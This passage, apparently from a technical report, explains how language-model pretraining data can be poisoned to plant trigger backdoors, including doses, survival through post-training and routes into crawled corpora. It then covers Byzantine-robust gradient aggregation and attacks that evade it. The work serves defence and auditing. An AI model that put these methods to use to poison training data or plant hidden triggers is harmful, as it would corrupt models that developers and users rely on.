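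Deduplication removes repeated documents. Heuristic filters use simple rules to reject pages from blocklisted addresses, documents of unsuitable length, and text with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a document if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two common English function words. Finally, a quality classifier scores each document and keeps it if the score exceeds a threshold set for its topic. Some developers then use a language model to rephrase the surviving text in cleaner prose, a step called synthetic rewriting.

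Screening is meant to raise the quality of the text. Graf and colleagues observe that the filters assess whole documents and were not designed to find a malicious passage inside a good one.

### Gibberish on a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models from scratch on poisoned text and tested whether the effect persisted in the finished chatbots. The models had 600 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. For the attack they called denial of service, the poison was imitation chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the assistant replied with random characters.

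They measured the result by perplexity, which shows how improbable a text of N tokens looks to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the judging model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the typical token has a probability of 1%, perplexity is 100. Zhang and colleagues counted any answer with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. They then gave the models ordinary post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The trigger still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and even 0.001% had a clear effect.

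If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of the data for a model with 13 billion weights is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which began as normal text and turned into gibberish after a trigger. They scattered these documents at random through the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

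Each model continued 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, and the test compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

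Further training on clean text is a poor way to remove a suspected backdoor, because the backdoor weakens slowly. Souly and colleagues tested this on a different model and backdoor. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. They compared three ways of mixing in the poison. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% in all three cases and fell slowly, at different rates. In another run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much longer than the one before.

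Post-training may do better, but the evidence conflicts. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training targeted the behaviour they had planted, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose post-training, and their backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, survived. Their lowest clearly effective dose was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or a million tokens, only about two and a half times the dose in Souly and colleagues' later study. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through full post-training, so whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive it remains untested.

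### Whether this counts as an availability failure

Both teams call the attack denial of service, which accurately describes what happens to a subscriber whose message contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could also add the trigger to their pages to stop language models from using them.

Training that plants a backdoor still produces a valid and usable model, which is all that training-stage availability requires. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. The backdoor does no harm until somebody supplies the trigger. A provider that has identified the trigger can strip that string from incoming text within minutes, whereas a model that has become worse at everything needs retraining.

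It seems best to say that training-stage availability is intact and that the deployed service has a dormant fault. If the trigger is a rare string, the fault stays dormant until an attacker sends that string. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor with a different effect and showed that its trigger can be ordinary text found in users' own requests. If a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish had such a trigger, subscribers would set it off themselves, and blocking that text would block legitimate mail.

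### Evidence that poisoning makes large models worse in general

The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents applies to backdoors. It does not show that 250 documents could make a large model worse at everything, which is what indiscriminate poisoning does to a classifier.

The most direct evidence comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights at various poison rates ε and compared each with a clean model that had the same design and the same number of training tokens. Their measure was the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, with no trigger present:

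Δ(ε) = PPL_poisoned(ε) / PPL_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

Both gibberish and language-switching poison raised Δ, and the rise roughly followed this power law. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades at low doses. Clean training ideally ends at a minimum of the loss, where small changes in the weights barely raise it. Halder and colleagues prove that if poison shifts the weights smoothly, by an amount proportional to ε, the damage therefore grows as ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the harm. The exponents they measured were generally not whole numbers, and early in training they were near 1, where a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the harm. They suggest this is because training stops before the model has fully learned the rarer patterns in the data, where poison has the most influence.

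Small amounts of poison may thus do more damage than the smooth theory predicts, but the damage still shrinks with the poisoned share. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies did, and they caution that the law may not hold at very low rates. Because they kept the total number of tokens fixed, part of the damage may come from the loss of clean text rather than from the poison itself. But they did not design their poison to cause general damage, so a dedicated attacker might do more.

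Other studies use even larger shares of bad data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot" (2025)*, researchers trained four language models further on junk posts from Twitter/X. As the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%, a score on science questions fell from 72.1 to 57.2, and one on a long-context task fell from 83.7 to 52.3. The study tested bad data rather than an attack, and no outsider could replace a developer's entire corpus. Noise can also make the loss diverge, so that training yields no usable model. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence (2026)* tested this by adding random tokens to part of the data mixture for Llama 4. When the noise was drawn from just five different tokens, the divergence rate was almost the same whether those tokens were common or rare in clean text. A filter that looks only for unusual characters could therefore miss noise that makes the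 loss diverge.

The trade site Red Hot Cyber reports that a campaign called Poison Fountain is already trying to degrade models in general. It asks website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty code so that crawlers will collect them. Its supporters cite research that Anthropic published in October 2025, apparently the study by Souly and colleagues, as proof that a few documents are enough to do this. The study doesn't support that claim, because its models worked normally whenever the trigger was absent. On present evidence, the size of a corpus gives real protection against general degradation but almost none against a planted trigger.

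### Auditing the pipeline

An attacker's text still has to get into the corpus. Zhang and colleagues based their case on Wikipedia, where earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the tokens. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the OLMo models at the time, so this route alone could have poisoned up to 0.27% of the corpus. But in Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents. Graf and colleagues studied comments on ordinary websites and developed a method, HalfLife, to estimate how many would reach the training data.

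HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they saved copies of pages and replaced the comments with short question-and-answer passages, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extraction program and the Dolma 3 filters, and posted nothing on live sites.

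| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the captured comments, and the final figure is about 0.13%. Deduplication removed nothing more, presumably because the pages around the comments differed.

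The heuristic rules contribute most to the protection, but much of it is accidental. The English filter presumably rejects many pages only for being in another language. A team training a multilingual model would have to drop this filter, which would raise the chance of inclusion to 0.33% if nothing else changed. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results suggest that whether a comment survives filtering depends largely on the page around it.

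An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus needs to post roughly 6,300 comments on pages that accept them, because about 4% of those comments get through. If the attacker also tries pages that don't accept comments, the success rate falls to 0.13% and the attacker must try about 190,000 pages. Defenders shouldn't rely much on the larger number, because an attacker can skip pages without comments with almost no effort.

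Several other factors make the attack harder. In a separate sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators who delete the comment before the crawler arrives, or for server defences that aren't visible in a saved page. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain 12,500 tokens of poison, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained 420,000. Nobody has shown whether the attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. The inclusion rates are also for fluent English, and gibberish would probably be included less often.

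An audit can also rule out a channel. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load through scripts that the crawler never runs. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, and none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser. A data team can safely give advertisements a low priority.

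Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text, removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed every filter, then had a small language model rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Only 1.2% of the documents with gibberish still contained both the trigger and the garbled text. If that rate applied to comments generally, the attacker would need about 530,000 of them instead of 6,300. But false claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. These claims threaten a model's integrity rather than its availability. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning reduced these figures to 54.0% and 51.3%.

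Rewriting web text with a language model is a strong defense of availability against the attack that researchers have demonstrated most clearly. It takes a lot of compute, since the model has to process the entire corpus, and it may introduce errors of its own. The protection also depends on discarding the originals, because training on both versions keeps the gibberish in the data.

### What to log, sample and filter

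For each document, the team should record the web address, the crawl date, every filter score and the point in the run at which the model trained on it. If someone discovers poison later, the team can use this last entry to find a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the poison, and restart from there. The extraction program should also mark passages written by readers. Graf and colleagues recommend either removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing all comments would discard the content of forums, so separate filtering seems the better default.

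Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls to flag text that readers have recently added. Human reviewers should check these passages instead of a random sample. They should also check odd strings that recur on unrelated sites, because a fixed trigger has to appear in many poisoned documents for the model to learn it. Deduplicating whole documents won't reveal this repetition. Searching for such strings will also find many innocent matches, such as error messages and licence terms.

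Perplexity filters should score individual passages as well as whole documents. Suppose a page has 950 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by a comment of 50 random tokens with a perplexity of about 50,000. Because perplexity averages logarithms, the whole page scores only about 30, similar to slightly awkward prose. Scoring the comment separately makes it easy to detect. This requires running a small language model over the whole corpus, and the filter will also remove some legitimate tables, code and serial numbers. Zhang and colleagues add that broad rule-based filters can remove the experiences of marginalised groups, so the team should check which kinds of writing its filters discard.

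The team can measure its own pipeline the way HalfLife does. It could insert 10,000 harmless marked passages into copies of pages with comments and count how many remain after each step. At the rates above, about 400 would reach the end, enough to show whether a change to a filter had let noticeably more through. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, to learn how much poison affects the finished model.

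These steps make poisoning harder but do not prevent it. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker must submit n/(1 − r) to get n through. Getting 250 past a filter that catches 99% takes 25,000 submissions, which is a serious obstacle for someone posting by hand but a smaller one for someone with automated accounts. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as varied, ordinary prose that states a rule for the model to follow, which leaves filters very little to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, describes poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, one of which paraphrased every sample. Ordinary evaluation may not expose the poison that filters miss. After pretraining, the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored, on average, within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks.

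## Combining work from machines that may be hostile

Screening the data is not enough if the machines that process it report false results. In data-parallel training, every worker holds a complete copy of the model. After each round, a central machine called the parameter server averages the workers' gradients and sends out the updated weights. The e-mail provider controls every machine when it trains in its own data centre, but not when it rents cheap computing power from strangers or uses federated learning. In federated learning, subscribers' phones train the spam classifier on mail that never leaves the phones. The phones, or clients, send the server only their updates, which are the changes they made to the weights.

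A Byzantine worker is a machine that may send any values at all. A faulty chip can make an honest machine Byzantine, but a hostile owner can choose the values that do the most harm.

### One worker can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one Byzantine worker is enough to dictate an average. Suppose n workers send vectors V₁ to Vₙ, each with one number per weight, and the server computes F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where no λ is zero. In a plain average, every λ is 1/n. An attacker who controls worker n and wants the result to be some vector U sends

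Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, which cancel, so F = U. The attacker must know the other vectors to make F exactly U, but can ruin the training run without knowing them by sending a very large vector.

If five workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100 for a single weight, the mean is −19.2, and a server that uses it moves the weight in the wrong direction and about nineteen times as far as it should. The median is 1.0. If the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, it gets about 0.97. Both results are close to the four honest workers' mean of 1.0.

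### Rules that limit a minority

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. For the median, the server sorts the workers' values for a weight and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine workers it wants to withstand. If more than f workers are Byzantine, they can pull the average as far as they like.

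Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues invented, treats each update as a whole. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it uses the update with the lowest total. With five workers and f = 1, two neighbours count. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, the 0.9 and the 1.1 score 0.02, and the −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could control the result if the server counted the distances to all the others. One would send a very distant update, which would drag the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other would send that average. The server would choose it, because the average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them.

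Krum keeps one worker's update and discards the rest. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it averages the four honest values here and also returns 1.0. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then trims the extreme values for each weight. It needs the trimming because a large change to one weight hardly affects the distance between two updates with millions of weights.

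Norm-bounding is much simpler. The server shrinks any update longer than τ to length τ, then takes a plain average. If τ is 2, the −100 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4, which is a poor result. But if only one worker in a thousand were malicious and the rest sent 1.0, the mean would be 0.997.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of these rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. In the table, n is the number of workers and d the number of weights.

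| Rule | Byzantine workers tolerated out of 100 | Server's work per round grows with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | nd | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | No proven number | nd | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49 | nd | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 49 | nd log n | 86.6% |
| Krum | 48 | n²d | 46.9% |
| MultiKrum | 49 | n²d | 86.2% |
| Bulyan | 24 | n²d or more | 81.1% |

Krum's loss of almost 40 points is hard to justify for a provider that may never be attacked, when MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lose almost nothing. Krum and MultiKrum also become slow as workers join. With 100 workers, the server has to compare 4,950 pairs of updates in every round, and each update is as long as the model. The number of attackers a method tolerates only marks where a mathematical guarantee exists, and a model trained with 49 attackers may still be poor.

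### Lies within the normal spread

In the five-worker example, the trimmed mean is 0.97 whether the attacker sends −100 or 0.9. In both cases the server drops one low value and the 1.1, then averages the same three numbers. A plausible value therefore causes the same small error as an absurd one, without attracting attention. The attacker can cause such an error in every weight in every round.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) built an attack on this principle. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's. They all send the same value, slightly to one side of the mean but close enough that some honest workers' values lie further out on that side. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two such honest values are enough to make a majority of 26, so the median falls at or beyond the attackers'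 value.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation, accuracy fell in relative terms by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and only 28% with a plain average. With Krum, it fell by a third even when just 5% of the workers were malicious.

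The plain average did best because it diluted the attack. When a fifth of the workers shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum selects the most typical update, but even an honest update is far from the mean in some of a million dimensions. An update that is slightly wrong in every dimension can therefore be closer to the rest than any honest one. The provider still can't go back to plain averaging, because the attackers could have one machine send an enormous value.

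Baruch and colleagues thought spoiling a model in this way was of limited interest, because a server that tests the model after each round would notice and could block groups of workers until accuracy recovered. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident that the server would notice. A provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may be unable to tell that it could have reached 85%. Training a smaller reference model on trusted machines would give the provider a comparison.

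### How far a rule can be pushed

The five-worker example shows one rule's error on one set of numbers. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) defined a robustness coefficient that covers every possible set:

κ* = max ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [ (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ]

F is the aggregation rule, S is any group of n − f workers that might be the honest ones, and x̄_S is their mean. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the variance among the honest workers. In the example, the honest variance is 0.005 and the trimmed mean's squared error is about 0.0011, a ratio of 0.22. The plain average has a ratio of about 82,000, and more extreme false values would raise it without limit. The coefficient is the largest ratio that any inputs can produce or approach.

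No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), because the server has no way to identify the honest workers. Suppose five workers send −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.99. MultiKrum with m = 4 drops the −1, which is slightly further from the rest than the 0.99, and returns about 0.25. If the worker who sent 0.99 was the malicious one, the honest mean was −0.25. The squared error is about 0.25 and the honest variance is about 0.19. Their ratio is about 4/3, which is four times the minimum of 1/3 for one malicious worker in five.

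Engineers preferred MultiKrum to Krum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles and colleagues supplied one. When MultiKrum keeps n − f updates, its coefficient is at most

[(n − f)/(n − 2f)] · [ (√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√(n − f) + f/(n − f) ]²

or (1 + √2)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), whichever is smaller. For 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, their results put MultiKrum's coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 and Krum's between 1.2 and 6.6. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds alone don't settle which rule has the lower coefficient here.

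The coefficient matters because it limits how good the finished model can be. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, who introduced an earlier version of it, proved that training for T rounds with exact gradients finds weights θ for which

‖∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

L_H is the average loss on the honest workers' data, and its gradient is zero at a minimum. C depends on the starting point and on how smooth the loss is. G² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another. Longer training shrinks C/T but does not change 4κG². If all honest workers have the same kind of data, G is zero and the attackers do no lasting harm in this idealised setting. However, a small gradient does not guarantee an accurate neural network. Real workers also estimate their gradients from small batches, which adds noise that can make attacks harder to detect.

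### Honest workers with unusual data

A phone whose owner gets mostly Finnish mail sends updates unlike those of the other phones, and the server cannot distinguish them from a hostile phone's updates. Dropping such updates makes the classifier worse at Finnish mail even when nobody is attacking, but accepting them means also accepting equally unusual updates from attackers. Better aggregation cannot remove this problem entirely. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G². In a data centre, the provider can make G small by shuffling the data before dividing it among the workers, but it can't shuffle mail that has to stay on subscribers' phones.

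Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing to get closer to this limit. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the first example, each of the four honest values becomes 1.0, while the −100 becomes about −24.3. The trimmed mean is then exactly 1.0, instead of 0.97 without mixing. Mixing makes honest updates more alike, so harmful ones are harder to disguise. It needs about as much computation as Krum.

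If a rule has coefficient κ, adding the mixing step gives a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This is a large improvement when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 workers, the upper bound for Krum falls from 5.9 to about 0.6. With ten attackers it stays near 6.6, so the proof doesn't show any benefit from mixing.

In experiments, mixing helped even with many attackers. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious, and gave the honest workers very different proportions of each digit. They tried five attacks on each rule, and the table shows accuracy under the most damaging one. Without attackers, the network reached 98.0%.

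| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum alone did no better than guessing among ten digits, and even the best combination lost 19 points of accuracy. These figures use the highest accuracy reached during each run, so the final models may have been worse. When honest workers' data differ this much, a provider should not expect aggregation to keep the model usable with a quarter of the workers hostile.

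### Do real attackers control enough clients?

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that attackers could defeat aggregation rules with proven guarantees. The attackers worked out which way each weight would move in an honest round, then chose updates that pushed the result the other way as far as the server's rule allowed. Against Krum, the malicious workers sent nearly identical updates, so that each made the others look typical. With 20 of 100 workers malicious, a neural network's error on MNIST rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. These attackers knew only the data and models on their own machines. When they knew every worker's data and models, the error under the trimmed mean reached 23%.

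The guarantees were correct, but they describe how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows and ignore constant factors, which can be large enough to ruin a real model. Most of the damage also depended on attackers controlling the updates directly. When attackers only flipped the labels on their own machines, the error stayed almost unchanged under Krum and the trimmed mean, although it rose to 16% under the median.

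Fang and colleagues also tested each update on trusted validation data and rejected those that raised the loss most, much as Nelson's spam filter tested new messages. This sometimes worked against the attack designed for the trimmed mean, but not against the one designed for Krum. Many newer rules also need trusted data at the server. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) argues that collecting such data may violate the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect. This objection seems strong for a group of hospitals but weak for a provider that already has volunteers' labelled mail.

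Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this research exaggerated the danger to federated systems in production. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of the clients. The researchers priced a phone at about $25, so even 0.01% of the clients would cost $2.5 million, not including paying people to take over the phones and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone with that many hacked phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

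| | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 1,000 to 34,000 in the main tests; up to billions in production |
| Clients used in each round | All | 25 to 50 in the main tests |
| Share under attack | 20% | Up to 0.01% if the attacker writes the updates, 0.1% if he can only alter data |
| Fake clients | Possible | The provider keeps them out |
| Attacker's knowledge | His own workers, or all of them | His own clients |

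With these smaller shares of malicious clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that robust rules and norm-bounding worked well. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings. Norm-bounding protected the model about as well as far more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against attackers who could only alter data.

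The paper also describes the plain average as highly robust, which goes too far. When 0.01% of clients sent malicious updates, the accuracy of the model trained with it fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on a set of handwritten characters. The same paper describes a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a production service. The results support using a low-overhead defence rather than no defence.

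The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues showed what attackers can do when they control a large minority of the machines, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that attackers rarely control that many. A run with 100 volunteers' machines is closer to the first case, because one person could plausibly supply 20 of them, while a service with millions of verified phones is closer to the second.

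Much then depends on how easily an attacker can create fake clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop instead of hacking real ones. They also noticed that earlier attacks often pushed a weight up in one round and down in the next, which undid much of the damage. Their attack keeps pushing each weight in the same direction, so the damage accumulates even if a defence weakens the attack every round. It broke eight defences without any knowledge of the honest clients, and in many cases it reduced the model to random guessing. They also designed a detector for these consistent pushes, but a slightly varied attack got past it.

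Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a provider with millions of fake accounts should first improve its checks that each client is a real device. This is sound advice, but it makes the defence depend on those checks rather than on the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that if the checks fail, the aggregation rule will not protect the model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely agree with Shejwalkar in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They re-tested published attacks with randomly chosen clients, uneven data and devices of different speeds, and many became weaker or less stable. In their example, a system picks 10 of 100 clients per round. To be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in a given round, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100. Some attacks need far fewer. An attacker with 20 of the 100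 would have at least one client in about 90% of rounds, and one is enough against a plain average.

Other researchers have changed their attacks to address the criticism. *BadSampler* (2024) stays within the production ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, and *XFED* (2026) studies malicious clients that do not coordinate.

Most federated learning software still has no such defence built in. Only three of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed list a robust rule. Some also offer secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This protects subscribers' privacy, but it also prevents the server from comparing individual updates or finding the bad one.

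The sensible starting point for the provider's phones is device checks, norm-bounding and a test on holdout mail every few rounds. If accuracy falls, the server can switch to a trimmed mean or MultiKrum while engineers look for the source by checking for groups of nearly identical updates and for clients that keep pushing the same weights in the same direction.

### When there is nothing to average

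Some projects train a model across volunteers' machines with no central server. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that honest machines in such a project may exclude different peers and end up with different models. It proposes that the honest machines agree on which contributions to count and on a common rule for excluding a machine, and shows that they don't need to agree on the order in which contributions arrive.

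Large models raise another difficulty because a volunteer's machine may be too small to hold a complete copy. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It receives activations (the intermediate results for a batch of text) from the previous stage, runs its layers and passes new activations to the next. Gradients later pass back through the stages in reverse order. Several workers may serve one stage, but each handles different text, so their activations should differ. The next stage needs the correct activations for each batch, so a median across workers would be useless to it. One false set of activations also spoils every later stage's work on that batch.

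SENTINEL addresses this by checking the traffic between stages. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines called verifiers between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. Each verifier keeps a running average

m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)h̄_t

where h̄_t is the mean of the activations that the stage's workers send at step t. With β = 0.9, the newest step counts for 10% and older steps fade gradually. A second average with β = 0.8 follows the gradients. The verifier measures how far each worker's output lies from the running average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. If any of the four is abnormal, it flags the worker. The history is essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared workers only with the current step's mean, just 23% of the workers it flagged were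 malicious and training went badly wrong.

Normal deviations change as the model learns, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. The verifier keeps the deviations from the last 100 steps, finds their quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, and flags a new deviation Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, the rule flags any deviation at or below 0.7 or at or above 1.3. A worker that skipped its computation and returned the running average would have a deviation of zero, so the rule would flag it. The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

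False activations at stage 3 would make honest workers at stages 4 and 5 look malicious, so when a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers at later stages. They label any anomalies in that batch "tainted by upstream", flag no workers for them, and leave the batch out of their averages. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the running average of the gradients so that training can continue.

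Each anomaly adds a point to the worker's count, and 100 clean steps remove one. A worker that reaches five points is banned. A single deviation more than 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a language model with 600 million weights, split into 16 stages with 8 workers each. Two workers at each stage were malicious. When these sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it, about the same as in a run without attackers. SENTINEL typically banned such workers within seven steps. It also caught attackers who knew the method and kept their own running averages to drift away slowly.

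SENTINEL completely missed some attacks on gradients, including ones that reversed gradients or randomly flipped some of their signs. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the missed attacks do little harm, and they prove that the error from undetected workers is limited in proportion to the threshold. The worst of these attacks raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which increases perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 19%. That is far from a collapse, but it is not negligible.

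Performance was less consistent at larger sizes. In a test with 256 workers, SENTINEL caught only 26% of the attackers who added noise to their activations. In a test with a 1.2-billion-weight model, it caught all the attackers who sent outdated activations, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest. The largest test used a 4-billion-weight model and 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the attackers, and 94.9% of the workers it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they do not show whether small undetected errors would add up over a full training run.

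SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers and the workers holding the first and last layers are trustworthy. Training must also begin with a warm-up, 1,000 steps in these tests, in which every worker is honest, because otherwise the running averages would start out wrong. An organisation can meet these conditions by running the verifiers itself and beginning on its own machines, but a project in which no participant trusts any other cannot.

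Malicious workers must also be a minority at every stage, which is harder to ensure than a minority overall. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if workers join stages at random, all p stages of d workers have an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 1%, the formula allows about 490 malicious workers out of 1,600, or 31%. For stages of 8 workers, as in most of the tests, it gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. The tests placed exactly two or three attackers at each stage, which avoided the problem. If 32 attackers had taken random places among the 128, an average of 1.7 of the 16 stages would have had no honest majority. A project that uses SENTINEL therefore needs many workers per stage, or enough of its own workers at each stage to guarantee an honest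 majority.

One way to catch hostile workers is to have a second worker repeat each computation and compare the results, as Lin Lu and others proposed in 2024. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit this method with catching every attacker, but it halves the speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens a second. In a comparable test with mixed attacks, SENTINEL caught 87.2% of the attackers at full speed. Its verifiers need no graphics processors and cost about 15 cents an hour each to rent, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

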